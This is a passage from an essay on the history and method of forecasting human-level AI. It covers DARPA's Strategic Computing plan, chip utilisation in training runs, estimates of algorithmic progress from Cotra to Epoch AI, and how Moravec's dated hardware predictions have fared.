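Waltz expected machine intelligence to arrive well after 2017. He thought hardware would probably be the easiest part, and that working out the structure of the mind and engineering the software would take until long after that date. Even then, a machine might need up to twenty years to learn what an adult knows, and the first attempt would probably fail. This lag, L, is much longer than in most forecasts of the time. Waltz also gave a good reason why programmers could not write the software by hand. The best size for a programming team is about five people, and a truly intelligent system would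 be larger than anything programmers had ever attempted, so it would have to learn most of its structure from experience.

Five years later, Hiroaki Kitano, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon and the Japanese company NEC, argued more broadly that AI needed a combination of massive computing, massive data and a suitable model of the task. He illustrated the need for a suitable model with SPHINX, a speech recogniser whose accuracy rose as its designers improved the model. With all three, he expected computers to reach grandmaster level at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, partly by remembering the recorded games of human masters. Kitano gave no date. In 2016, 23 years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, with neural networks that had first learned from about 30 million positions in human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, played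 better without learning from any human games.

Kitano thought it would be feasible within five years to build a silicon wafer that held up to 2 million examples and compared them at 70 trillion operations per second. Supercomputers first reached that speed in late 2004, with more than 30,000 processors, and single AI chips reached it around 2017, at 16-bit precision. The wafer was to be partly analogue and could do only one job, so its operations aren't closely comparable with theirs. No such wafer became a product, because the market for memory-based reasoning was too small to pay for one.

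### Strategic Computing

In its 1983 plan for Strategic Computing, DARPA tried to make sure the new computers would have a use by choosing three military applications and deriving the technical targets from them. The applications were an autonomous land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the commander of an aircraft-carrier group manage a battle. They were meant to "pull" the technology along. But of the $295 million planned for the first three years, $159 million was for chips, computers and AI methods, and $48 million was for the applications.

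In the plan, DARPA argued for a new generation of computers with a story about a radar that could follow aircraft automatically. In a recent conflict, the enemy sent four aircraft in a tight group that suddenly split in four directions. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all of them. Programmers at home found a simple solution, but it took several days to get it to the front. A faster computer running the same program would also have lost the aircraft, because it would still have had no way to deal with a situation that its programmers had not foreseen.

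The plan's long-term target for the vehicle's vision was the trillion operations per second already mentioned. The plan also called for an expert system of about 6,500 rules to steer the vehicle, running at 7,000 rules per second when existing systems managed 50 to 100. For battle management, it called for about 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions per second. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* notes that DARPA also derived its speech targets from the applications, with computers expected to understand 10,000 words in an office, or 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit.

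| Application | What it delivered |
|---|---|
| Land vehicle | By 1987, road-following at roughly 20 km/h and a 600-metre drive over rough ground at 3 km/h |
| Pilot's assistant | Demonstrations in flight simulators, and a later Army project for helicopters |
| Battle management | Planning software at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters that suggested replacements when a ship dropped out |

Battle management came closest to daily use, but the software did a much narrower task than the plan described and ran on workstations instead of massively parallel machines. A related program, DART, helped the US military plan transport for the Gulf War of 1991. Speech recognition also made good progress. SPHINX handled about 1,000 words in 1988, and by the mid-1990s research systems could transcribe newspaper text read aloud with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, although transcribing words is easier than understanding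 them.

DARPA wound down the land vehicle at the end of the 1980s. A trillion operations per second arrived in 1996, only four years after the end of the vision schedule, but in a machine that filled a large room and could not have fitted in a vehicle. The requirement also turned out to be too high. In 2005 Stanley, a car built at Stanford, won a later DARPA competition by driving itself 132 miles across the Mojave Desert, averaging 19 miles an hour. Its six computers had laptop-class processors and together could do at most about 40 billion arithmetic operations per second, 1/25 of the plan's figure. Stanley had laser range-finders, satellite positioning and software that had learned to recognise drivable ground. It also followed a marked course, mostly on desert tracks, which was easier than crossing unknown country. Still, the plan's requirement came from scaling up a slow program, so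 it reflected that program's methods, just as Moravec's conversion of Deep Blue reflected the chess programs of 1997.

Roland and Shiman (2002) report in their history *Strategic Computing* that even veterans of the programme disagreed about its goals and achievements, although most believed it had made a historic contribution. DARPA commissioned the book and then withdrew its funding, partly because a favourable history would have looked like a whitewash. The disagreement is understandable because the money helped to create a parallel-computing industry and useful planning software, but the fast computers and the AI applications mostly developed separately.

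One small exception was Warp, a parallel computer at Carnegie Mellon that Strategic Computing also helped to pay for. Warp was good at floating-point arithmetic, and Dean Pomerleau used it in the late 1980s to train ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van from camera images. Training took about half an hour. ALVINN had no rules about roads and learned to steer from examples, which took a great deal of multiplication.

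### What today's training runs get from their chips

The matrix multiplication (multiplying tables of numbers) in neural networks divides well among processors and needs little data for the amount of work involved. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and columns each takes 2 billion operations on 2 million input numbers, or 1,000 operations per number. With tables ten times as wide and as tall, it takes 10,000 per number. With larger tables, chips therefore spend more of their time calculating and less waiting for data, which also explains why Bell's parallel machines did so well with 25,000 equations and so badly with 1,000.

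Engineers measure the result as model FLOP utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model strictly needs:

utilisation = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × time)

Google reported in 2022 that its language model PaLM trained at 46% of its chips' peak speed, and put the figure for GPT-3 at about 21%. Meta reported 38 to 43% in 2024 for the largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100 chips. The run required about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 68 days on all the chips at 40% of their 16-bit peak. Meta also reported that the model used 30.8 million chip-hours, which would be 78 days on all the chips and implies an average of about 35%.

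Several things account for the lost 60%. Chips have to exchange results after every step, over links much slower than their own circuits. Developers also split large models into stages on different chips, like an assembly line, and the line has to fill and empty. With p stages and m batches of text in each step, the idle share is

(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

so 16 stages and 64 batches leave the chips idle 19% of the time. Engineers have found ways to shrink this gap, but not to remove it. And hardware breaks. During 54 days of its Llama 3 run, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or one about every three hours, and a single failed chip can stop all the others.

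Amdahl's law also applies to training steps, because each step updates the model and depends on the update before it. A run like Llama 3's has about a million steps. A developer can use more chips by putting more text into each step, but beyond a certain size the extra text improves the update very little. After that, it is easier to use more chips to train a larger model than to finish training sooner.

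Running a trained model can use a far smaller share of a chip's peak speed than training it does. An H100 can fetch about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers per second from its memory and do 990 trillion operations per second, so it must do nearly 600 operations per number fetched to reach its peak. When it runs a language model for one user, it fetches each parameter for every token and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which is about 0.3% of peak. Serving 100 users together raises the figure to about 34%, because the chip uses each parameter for all of them before fetching the next. A forecaster who divides the world's peak computing power by the compute needed to run a model could therefore overestimate the number of artificial workers by a factor of three if chips serve 100 users at a time, or 300 if they serve one.

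Forecasters mostly avoid the old mistake when they estimate training compute. Published figures count the arithmetic a run actually performed, and a share of peak speed that stays near 40% does not affect a growth rate. The increase in that share from GPT-3 to Llama 3 was worth about one doubling. Reaching 100% would multiply useful work by only another 2.5, so forecasters cannot count on this source of growth for long.

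### Methods that suit the hardware

Efficient matrix multiplication may also be one reason neural networks won. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, wrote that a research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She argued that such lotteries can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. Specialised chips make the problem worse because they make it more expensive to try anything else.

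Researchers in the years of the Connection Machine also complained that hardware had shaped AI research. Waltz thought that serial computers had led AI to concentrate on searching through possibilities one by one. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) argued that computer design had strongly influenced researchers' models of thought. Even the parallel machines disappointed researchers working on stored knowledge. *MISC* (1995), a doctoral dissertation, observed that general-purpose parallel computers were by then optimised for numerical work.

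Neural networks are Hooker's best example. Geoffrey Hinton was one of the three researchers who called for massively parallel hardware in 1983, and his group trained AlexNet on gaming graphics cards 29 years later. Hardware wasn't the only cause of the delay, since AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled photographs and some improvements in method. But a forecaster in 1990 who judged neural networks by their results on the computers of the day would have greatly underrated them.

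*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also shape the hardware, by writing programs for chips that do not yet exist and so creating a market for them. Hillis went further and built a whole computer for AI, but found that AI work did not bring in enough money to support it. Today, by contrast, companies spend so much on AI chips that manufacturers design them around the requirements of the leading models.

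That makes it harder for methods that need different hardware to compete. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, could lead the field to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining all of it at once. The warning seems too strong for text diffusion, which also relies on matrix multiplication, as mixture-of-experts models do, and so can run reasonably well on the same chips. It would be much harder for the industry to move away from matrix multiplication than from the transformer.

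Suppose a better method relied on irregular links between pieces of knowledge, as Hillis's semantic networks did, and got 2% of a modern chip's peak instead of 40%. To match the current method's speed, it would have to reach the same ability with a twentieth of the operations. If it needed a tenth, it would use fewer FLOP but take twice as long on the same chips, so developers would not switch. If it needed a hundredth, they would switch even without chips suited to it, and the requirement, R, would fall sharply. Chips designed for it would follow about three years later and could bring another twentyfold gain. Forecasts that extend today's trends leave out both the fall in R and the gain from new chips, so a change of method could make them too late as easily as too early.

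## Forecasting better algorithms

Most forecasters of the 1980s and 1990s treated software as a lag, L, that they added once at the end of the calculation. Moravec set it close to zero in his early plan, while Waltz expected it to be long. But better algorithms reduce the computing power required every year, so a forecast that includes them needs a yearly rate for that decline.

Forecasters could have started measuring the rate of algorithmic improvement in the 1990s. The leading commercial programs for mathematical optimisation, which deals with problems such as airline scheduling, halved their solving time about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017 on the same hardware. The rate for chess is slower. Stockfish 8, released 19 years after Deep Blue's win, plays better than Deep Blue while examining about 1/250 as many positions a second, so the computing needed for championship chess fell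 by a factor of at least 1.3 a year.

With such a rate, the forecast becomes

years = log₁₀(R ÷ S(today)) ÷ (log₁₀ c + log₁₀ a)

The factor by which physical computing grows each year is c, and the factor by which better methods cut the computing requirement each year is a. Effective compute grows by their product, c × a, each year. The older forecasts in effect set a to 1.

### The study of image recognition

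Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors included a rate for algorithmic progress. The rate came chiefly from one study, as the passage reprinted in Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* shows. In that study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI took the accuracy that AlexNet reached in 2012 as a fixed target. They rebuilt six leading image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019, trained each one until it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations this took.

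The best network of 2019, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet to reach the same score. A curve through the six results shows the number of operations halving every 16 months, which makes *a*, the yearly improvement factor, about 1.7. The experiment holds the score fixed and compares the operations needed to reach it, as a compute forecast requires, whereas most tests of AI compare the scores of different models.

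Cotra also had a colleague's summary of a 2013 survey of six fields, which suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months. She then shaded the rate downward, to about 1.3 a year or one halving every 32 months, and gave two reasons:

- The studies covered narrow problems with clear tests, so large groups of researchers could work directly on the score. Nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so nobody could directly reduce the cost of training one.
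- A transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and the control of movement.

Cotra acknowledged that this part was weak. She had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main components of her model, and she expected many readers to change the number. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that she had spent her time on the wrong components. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research later guessed correctly that progress would be faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data.

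Both of Cotra's reasons for expecting a lower rate than the study's were sensible, but the true rate was higher. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard targets. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the ways to reach it with less computation. They still had plenty of room to improve at the frontier of AI.

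Cotra's first reason also lost its force as language models spread. She had expected transformative AI to lack a single well-defined measure that large teams could work directly on improving. Pretraining loss became such a measure once developers saw that lowering it brought a wide range of abilities.

### Crox's report card

John Crox's 2025 review compared the inputs of Davidson's model, which shares many of Cotra's assumptions, with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. The 10.7-fold growth rate for effective compute also comes from this review, whose results Alexander reports. The table's figure for the assumed growth of physical compute follows from its last two rows.

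| Input | What it covers | Assumption compared with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to spend | Money for chips and data centres | Fairly close |
| Computing per dollar | Better chips and economies of scale | Fairly close |
| Length of training runs | Time that chips spend on one leading model | Left out |
| Physical compute | Product of the three inputs above | About 2.8× a year assumed, 3.6× measured |
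| Algorithmic progress | Yearly fall in the compute needed | 1.3× assumed, 3.0× measured |
| Effective compute | Physical compute × algorithmic progress | 3.6× assumed, 10.7× measured |

By coincidence, physical compute alone grew as fast as the forecasters had expected effective compute to grow. Longer training runs are a temporary source of growth, because a run lasting several years would end with outdated methods.

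Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale. Alexander describes the forecast as spanning about twelve orders of magnitude, from GPT-3's 10²³ operations to around 10³⁵. The next table shows how long it takes to cover that range with different inputs.

| Inputs | Growth of effective compute | Time for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
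| As assumed | 3.6× a year | 22 years |
| Algorithmic progress at the image study's own rate, 1.7× | 4.7× | 18 years |
| Algorithmic progress at 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 years |
| Algorithmic progress and physical compute both corrected | 10.7× | 12 years |

Cotra's downward shading therefore moved her forecast about four years later, and her choice of study moved it another five. If she had used the image study's figure without lowering it, her forecast would still have been much too late.

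Counting from 2020, this simple division gives 2042 with the assumed growth and 2032 with the measured growth. Davidson's full model, in which AI also speeds up AI research, gave a median of 2043 with the old inputs. When Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers, the model gave 2030. Cotra's median was in the 2050s partly because her curves for spending and chip prices level off.

Alexander remarks that 2030 matches current opinion. This agreement is weak support for the corrected model, since Crox and the people who hold that opinion were looking at the same five years of data. The model's sensitivity to its inputs matters more. Correcting the input Cotra had studied least moved her date by about nine years, while dropping five of the six anchors she had put great effort into would hardly have changed it.

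### Why estimates run from three to sixty

Estimates of the current rate of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of twenty. Ho and colleagues made the most cited historical estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected the losses of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, halving roughly every eight months.

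In December 2025 Epoch AI published an estimate twice as high, about sixfold a year. It holds a model's measured ability fixed instead of its loss, using the index that combines many tests into one score. A statistical fit separates the improvement due to more training compute from the improvement due to better software.

A made-up example shows how to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that models trained with equal compute gain 8 points from one year to the next. The year's new methods then raise the score as much as using 10^(8 ÷ 10), or about 6.3, times the compute. If equal-compute models gained only 5 points a year, the factor would be 3.2. This calculation requires knowing how much compute each model was trained with, which outsiders have to estimate for closed models.

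*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, based on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. By this method, the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

The upper end of that range depends heavily on a few wasteful models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers seem to have used a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods. Any comparison that starts with one of them will show a huge saving a year later. The lower end does not depend on them, because ability levels these models do not affect still show savings of 16- to 26-fold a year.

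Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Pretraining loss misses the gains from later training, as OpenAI's o3 showed. In another case, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Such gains don't count as progress in a study that holds loss fixed.

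Catching up is also easier than leading. A developer who wants to match last year's best model knows that it can be done, and can train a small model on a larger one's output without counting the larger one's compute. The catch-up rate is therefore useful for predicting when an ability will become cheap enough for smaller companies. Threefold to sixfold a year is the better range for predicting when an ability will first appear. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold a year, together they cover Alexander's twelve orders of magnitude in nine years.

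### Gains that grow with scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the gain from better methods differs between models, whereas all these calculations multiply physical compute by the same factor for every model. They began with an estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Then they trained small models with the important innovations of those years removed one at a time, to measure each one's effect. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of ten. Others, whose effects they took from published work, added less than another factor of ten, leaving more than 99% of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

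Until about 2017, the usual language model was an LSTM, which reads text in order and carries a summary forward from word to word. Transformers replaced LSTMs because a transformer can look back directly at any earlier word. The advantage is modest in small models, but when Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at increasing sizes, the transformer's loss fell faster. By extending the two curves to the largest models, they could account for an efficiency gain of about 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

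The arithmetic follows from scaling laws. Suppose the removable part of the loss shrinks as the power α of training compute C with the old method, and as a larger power β with the new one. If both methods do equally well at some small scale C₀, the old method needs M times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss, where

M = (C ÷ C₀)^(β/α − 1)

If β/α is 1.2 and C₀ is 10¹⁵ operations (both values are made up for illustration), M is 10 for a model trained with 10²⁰ operations and 100 for one trained with 10²⁵. The measured gain rises tenfold between the two models without any new invention. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, an idea that researchers had long ago raises M by 29% a year.

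*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that draws on Gundlach and colleagues, identifies one other large correction. In 2020 Kaplan's scaling laws led developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. Hoffmann's team showed in 2022 that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text at about the same rate. The team's model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat a model four times its size trained with about the same compute. Because this gain came from correcting a mistake, developers could get it only once.

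A forecaster who expects training compute to keep growing at its past pace can still multiply the two rates, because the measured algorithmic rate already includes the gains from scale. If compute growth changes, multiplying the measured rates gives the wrong answer. Suppose physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, with scale contributing a factor of 1.29 to the 3.0, as in the example. If physical growth dropped to 1.3-fold a year, simple multiplication would predict that effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The correct figure would be 3.2-fold, and after ten years the simple forecast would be too high by a factor of almost eight.

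The opposite case, in which compute stands still and research speeds up, is central to the debate about a software intelligence explosion, also called the software-only singularity. Many models of this feedback loop depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. But if past efficiency gains were partly due to growing compute, estimates of r are too high.

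Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection and tries to work out its size. The answer depends on how a company measures its progress. Davidson guesses that companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's, and illustrates the effect with invented numbers:

| Calculation | Compute used with 2026 methods | Compute that 2025 methods would need for the same result | Gain |
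|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3× |
| With compute held at the 2025 level | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5× |

On these numbers, the usual calculation overstates the growth rate of efficiency by about 30%, since growth rates are calculated from logarithms. Correcting for this would lower an r of 1.5 to about 1.1, still implying an explosion, but would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, implying that progress fades. The correction is small, as Davidson argues, but it could change the forecast if r is near 1. It would be far larger if someone measured a method's gain after a thousandfold increase in compute. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the figures needed to determine the size of the correction.

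Running new methods at last year's scale does not show whether researchers could have found them without this year's computers to experiment on. Davidson (2026) had raised this problem himself two weeks earlier in *Updates from METR report*, writing that progress might be much slower if training compute could not grow and reveal methods that work only at new scales. He saw some evidence against this, since AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute, and METR had reported no foreseeable bottlenecks. However, compute was growing quickly throughout that period, so the doubling is weak evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing.

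Evidence from very small models is mixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, researchers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The record fell from 45 minutes to about three within a year, so large gains are possible without increasing scale. But the contest began with a program that nobody had tuned for speed, and part of the saving comes from using the chips better rather than from doing fewer operations. At least one of the contest's inventions, an optimiser called Muon, has since been used to train the very large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

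### The compute behind the Claude models

Outsiders can rarely check these estimates, but in December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI abilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the training compute behind Claude models were typically too high. backslashN relays a clarification that most of the 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ operations, even with reinforcement learning included.

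Such estimates can be off by a factor of two. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes them, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips. In a comment on that post, he halved the number after the disclosure and reduced his estimate of each model's active parameters from 650 billion to about 450 billion.

If outsiders overestimate how much compute the newest models used, they also underestimate algorithmic progress. Suppose a study finds that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell sixfold a year for two years, or 36-fold in total. If the newest models really used a quarter of the compute the study assumed, the total saving is 4 × 36 = 144-fold, or twelvefold a year. Epoch AI's estimate covers models up to November 2025, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the errors in its compute figures are.

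The disclosure also changes how the growth since 2020 divides between compute and methods. Compute grew about 330-fold, from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations to 10²⁶, or 2.6-fold a year over six years. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, better methods must have contributed the remaining factor of 4.1 a year, about 59% of the total on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment, attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of overall progress to algorithms. The strongest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, which would lower the 59% share somewhat.

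Anthropic may not be typical. IT之家 reports that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data. IT之家 also reports that when Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, it described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for deciding which models to regulate, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, that tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress. If they improve threefold a year, it offsets a little over two years.

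Kaplan still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is consistent with the claim that algorithms dominate, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. The model by Whitfill and colleagues includes this dependence. A forecaster who treats compute and algorithms as independent will expect too much progress if the supply of chips falters.

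### The break in OpenAI's loss trend

The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 also bear on the rate. Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to them for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February, about seven times as fast. METR gives a range of four to ten times for this estimate.

Reducing the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years on the earlier line and takes one year on the later one. Larger training runs could explain this acceleration just as well as faster algorithmic progress. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two causes.

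Outsiders cannot convert the fall into effective compute either, because they don't know E, the part of the loss that no training can remove. With the illustrative power of 0.15 for the removable part, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to about 20 times the compute if E is 0.5. If E is 0.7, the same fall is equivalent to about 4,000 times the compute, because it eliminates most of the removable loss.

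gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then a model known as Spud, around March 2026, brought two years of research into use at once, by the account of the company's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI also had far more computing power by then than its earlier pretraining runs had used, so it could follow with several larger runs in quick succession. gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the explanation that any other has to beat.

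If gw is right, the earlier line understates the underlying rate and the later one overstates it. The average since late 2022, over just more than three years at the slow rate and nine months at the fast one, is about 0.047 a year, roughly twice the slow rate. Extending the steep line would then repeat Moravec's mistake of 1976, when he built a one-time burst from cheap microprocessors into a ten-year forecast. The rival explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up pretraining research, in which case the steep line could continue or get even steeper. Another year of losses should help to tell the two explanations apart, since a backlog of old ideas eventually runs out.

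Test scores do not show a matching break. In simulations with artificial data, Epoch AI's method could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, yet the capability indexes have shown nothing like a sevenfold acceleration since February. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in a note of 5 December that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that predicts text better does not always gain as much from long reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

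For now, the break is better evidence about pretraining at OpenAI than about algorithmic progress in general. A forecaster who multiplied the sixfold rate by seven because of the break would be ignoring the measure of ability that the rate depends on.

### Is effective compute testable?

Effective compute can't be measured directly. A company's records show chip-hours and operations, but the multiplier for better methods has to be estimated by comparison with models that mostly do not exist. Differences between these estimates matter more over longer periods. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2026, the table shows the equivalent number of operations using 2020 methods, the unit of Cotra's anchors.

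| Assumed algorithmic progress, 2020–26 | Effective compute | Position among the anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× a year | 5 × 10²⁶ | Above the human lifetime |
| 3× | 7 × 10²⁸ | Below the short-horizon network |
| 6× | 5 × 10³⁰ | Just above the short-horizon network |
| 16× | 2 × 10³³ | Just above the medium-horizon network |
| 60× | 5 × 10³⁶ | Above the long-horizon network |

The same model can therefore fall short of the short-horizon anchor or exceed the long-horizon one. The last two rows rest on a misused catch-up rate, which comes from an analysis covering only two years. But even the range from threefold to sixfold doesn't settle whether developers have already passed the short-horizon anchor. The comparison that placed the frontier just below that anchor depended on the growth rate of 10.7. Someone could defend almost any anchor by choosing a suitable multiplier, much as Moravec could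 have defended almost any brain estimate by choosing a suitable efficiency for Kasparov.

Large multipliers also require long extrapolations. To claim that an LSTM would need thousands of times as much compute to match a transformer, researchers have to extend the LSTM's curve far beyond the largest LSTM trained so far. Nobody will test whether the curve holds, because that would mean spending billions of dollars on an obsolete design.

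Forecasts of algorithmic progress can be tested over short periods, however. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, developers should be able to match this year's model next year with a sixth of the compute. A company can check this by training small and medium-sized models at several scales, using both last year's methods and this year's, and comparing how performance improves with compute. The test would also show how much of the gain depends on scale. AI companies probably run such comparisons already, and publishing the results would cost them far less than a training run, though competitors would learn something about their methods.

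Cotra's rate could be checked this way because she wrote down a number. Within five years, Crox could compare it with the data, find that it was too low by more than a factor of two, and calculate a new date without rebuilding the model. Moravec assumed that programs would keep pace with hardware but gave no number, so when robots fell behind schedule, no one could tell whether the lag was slightly too short or the whole idea was wrong.

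But steady progress is still an assumption. Cotra distinguished incremental improvements from breakthroughs that make a practically impossible training run feasible, and a yearly rate describes only the incremental kind. McCarthy, who thought AI lacked ideas rather than computing power, would have said that the missing discoveries were breakthroughs. The transformer falls between the two. Researchers can express its advantage as a multiplier now that they have trained both it and earlier designs, but in 2016 they had no trend from which to predict it. An average over 2012 to 2023 spreads its effect across eleven years, including the five before it existed.

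## Setting a date and a range, and scoring the forecast

A forecaster who has settled on a requirement, a supply, a rate of algorithmic progress and a lag can calculate a year. Readers tend to remember the year and forget which event it referred to. For example, people still disagree about what Moravec predicted in his book *Mind Children* (1988).

Yudkowsky's dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, opens with an imaginary Moravec announcing strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and other readers replied by citing Moravec's book. Moravec had written that, if computers kept improving at the same rate, a "$10 million supercomputer before 2010" would reach the 10 trillion operations per second he thought a humanlike machine needed, and a $1,000 home computer would do so by 2030. Both dates come from the same hardware forecast, applied to different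 budgets. The home computer's price is 10,000 times lower, so computing power per dollar would have to double 13.3 times in the 20 years between the dates, or once every 18 months.

A heading in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) gives 40 years for machines to reach human equivalence, or about 2028, and a catalogue description of the book gives the same figure. Yudkowsky treated the year in which a rich laboratory could buy the hardware as Moravec's date for strong AI, which the text doesn't support. His main complaint, that a graph of computing power leaves out what people know about building minds, holds whichever year Moravec meant.

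### Three dates in one forecast

The hardware is available when a buyer can get the required speed at the stated price. Human-level AI becomes possible when somebody with access to such a machine also knows how to program or train it. It exists only after somebody has paid for and finished the work.

The hardware date is the easiest to forecast. Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argued in a note on AI timelines that capabilities, such as how much computing a sum of money will buy, are easier to predict than technical solutions (Muehlhauser 2016). Moravec's price forecast fits this well, since it held up even though the hardware turned out to be graphics chips rather than the quantum-interference components he expected.

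The second date matters. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined Hanson in commenting on Moravec's 1998 article, guessed that a desktop computer with less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips could match Deep Blue. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed and the rest was "a small matter of programming". In the twenty-eight years since, that work has taken hundreds of billions of dollars and far more computing than he had in mind.

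Useful machines can also arrive before the hardware date. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec expected the millionfold gap between personal computers and the brain to close in two or three decades from 1999, but added that robots could be useful with much less computing power. A forecast should name the ability as well as the event, because "AI that companies will pay for" and "AI equal to a person" can arrive decades apart.

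### How Moravec's date moved

In 2004 Moravec wrote a short, candid account of how his expectations had changed since the early 1970s. Few forecasters have left such a record.

| When | What he had in mind | Expected date | What prompted the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 | Intel had put a computer on one chip |
| End of the 1970s | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 | There would be no Apollo programme for AI |
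| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion operations per second for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | Even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely, and he had a new brain estimate |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion operations per second for $1,000 | About 2030 | A larger brain estimate and a faster fall in prices |

(The third row gives his price as he remembered it in 2004. The book has $1,000, and the tenfold difference is worth about five years.)

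Between 1974 and the mid-1980s, Moravec's forecast date moved roughly forty years later, mostly because he lost hope that anyone would pay for a big machine. The date then stopped moving, though anyone who had watched him until then could reasonably have concluded that human-level machines would always stay a few decades away. In the late 1990s he raised the requirement tenfold and, by his 2004 account, cut the budget tenfold. Together these changes should have delayed the date by ten years at the 18-month pace, but prices fell faster than that, which roughly made up for the delay. From 1988 onwards, the expected wait for the hardware shrank about as fast as the years passed, as it should when a forecast is working.

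Moravec's colleagues judged him by the opinion of the day. They considered his 1974 estimate "horribly pessimistic" because it put the computing power needed at a million times what they had. By 1998, Moravec reported, many long-time AI researchers scoffed at him as too optimistic and found a timescale of a few centuries more believable.

### Scoring the old forecasts

The table compares dated predictions with the state of AI in December 2026. It adds the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which estimated the requirement at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second and gave a range of years for each figure.

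| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030 | Right and early, in 2004 and about 2017 |
| Hardware | Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ in home computers before 2030 | Right by about 2025, if 16-bit graphics arithmetic counts |
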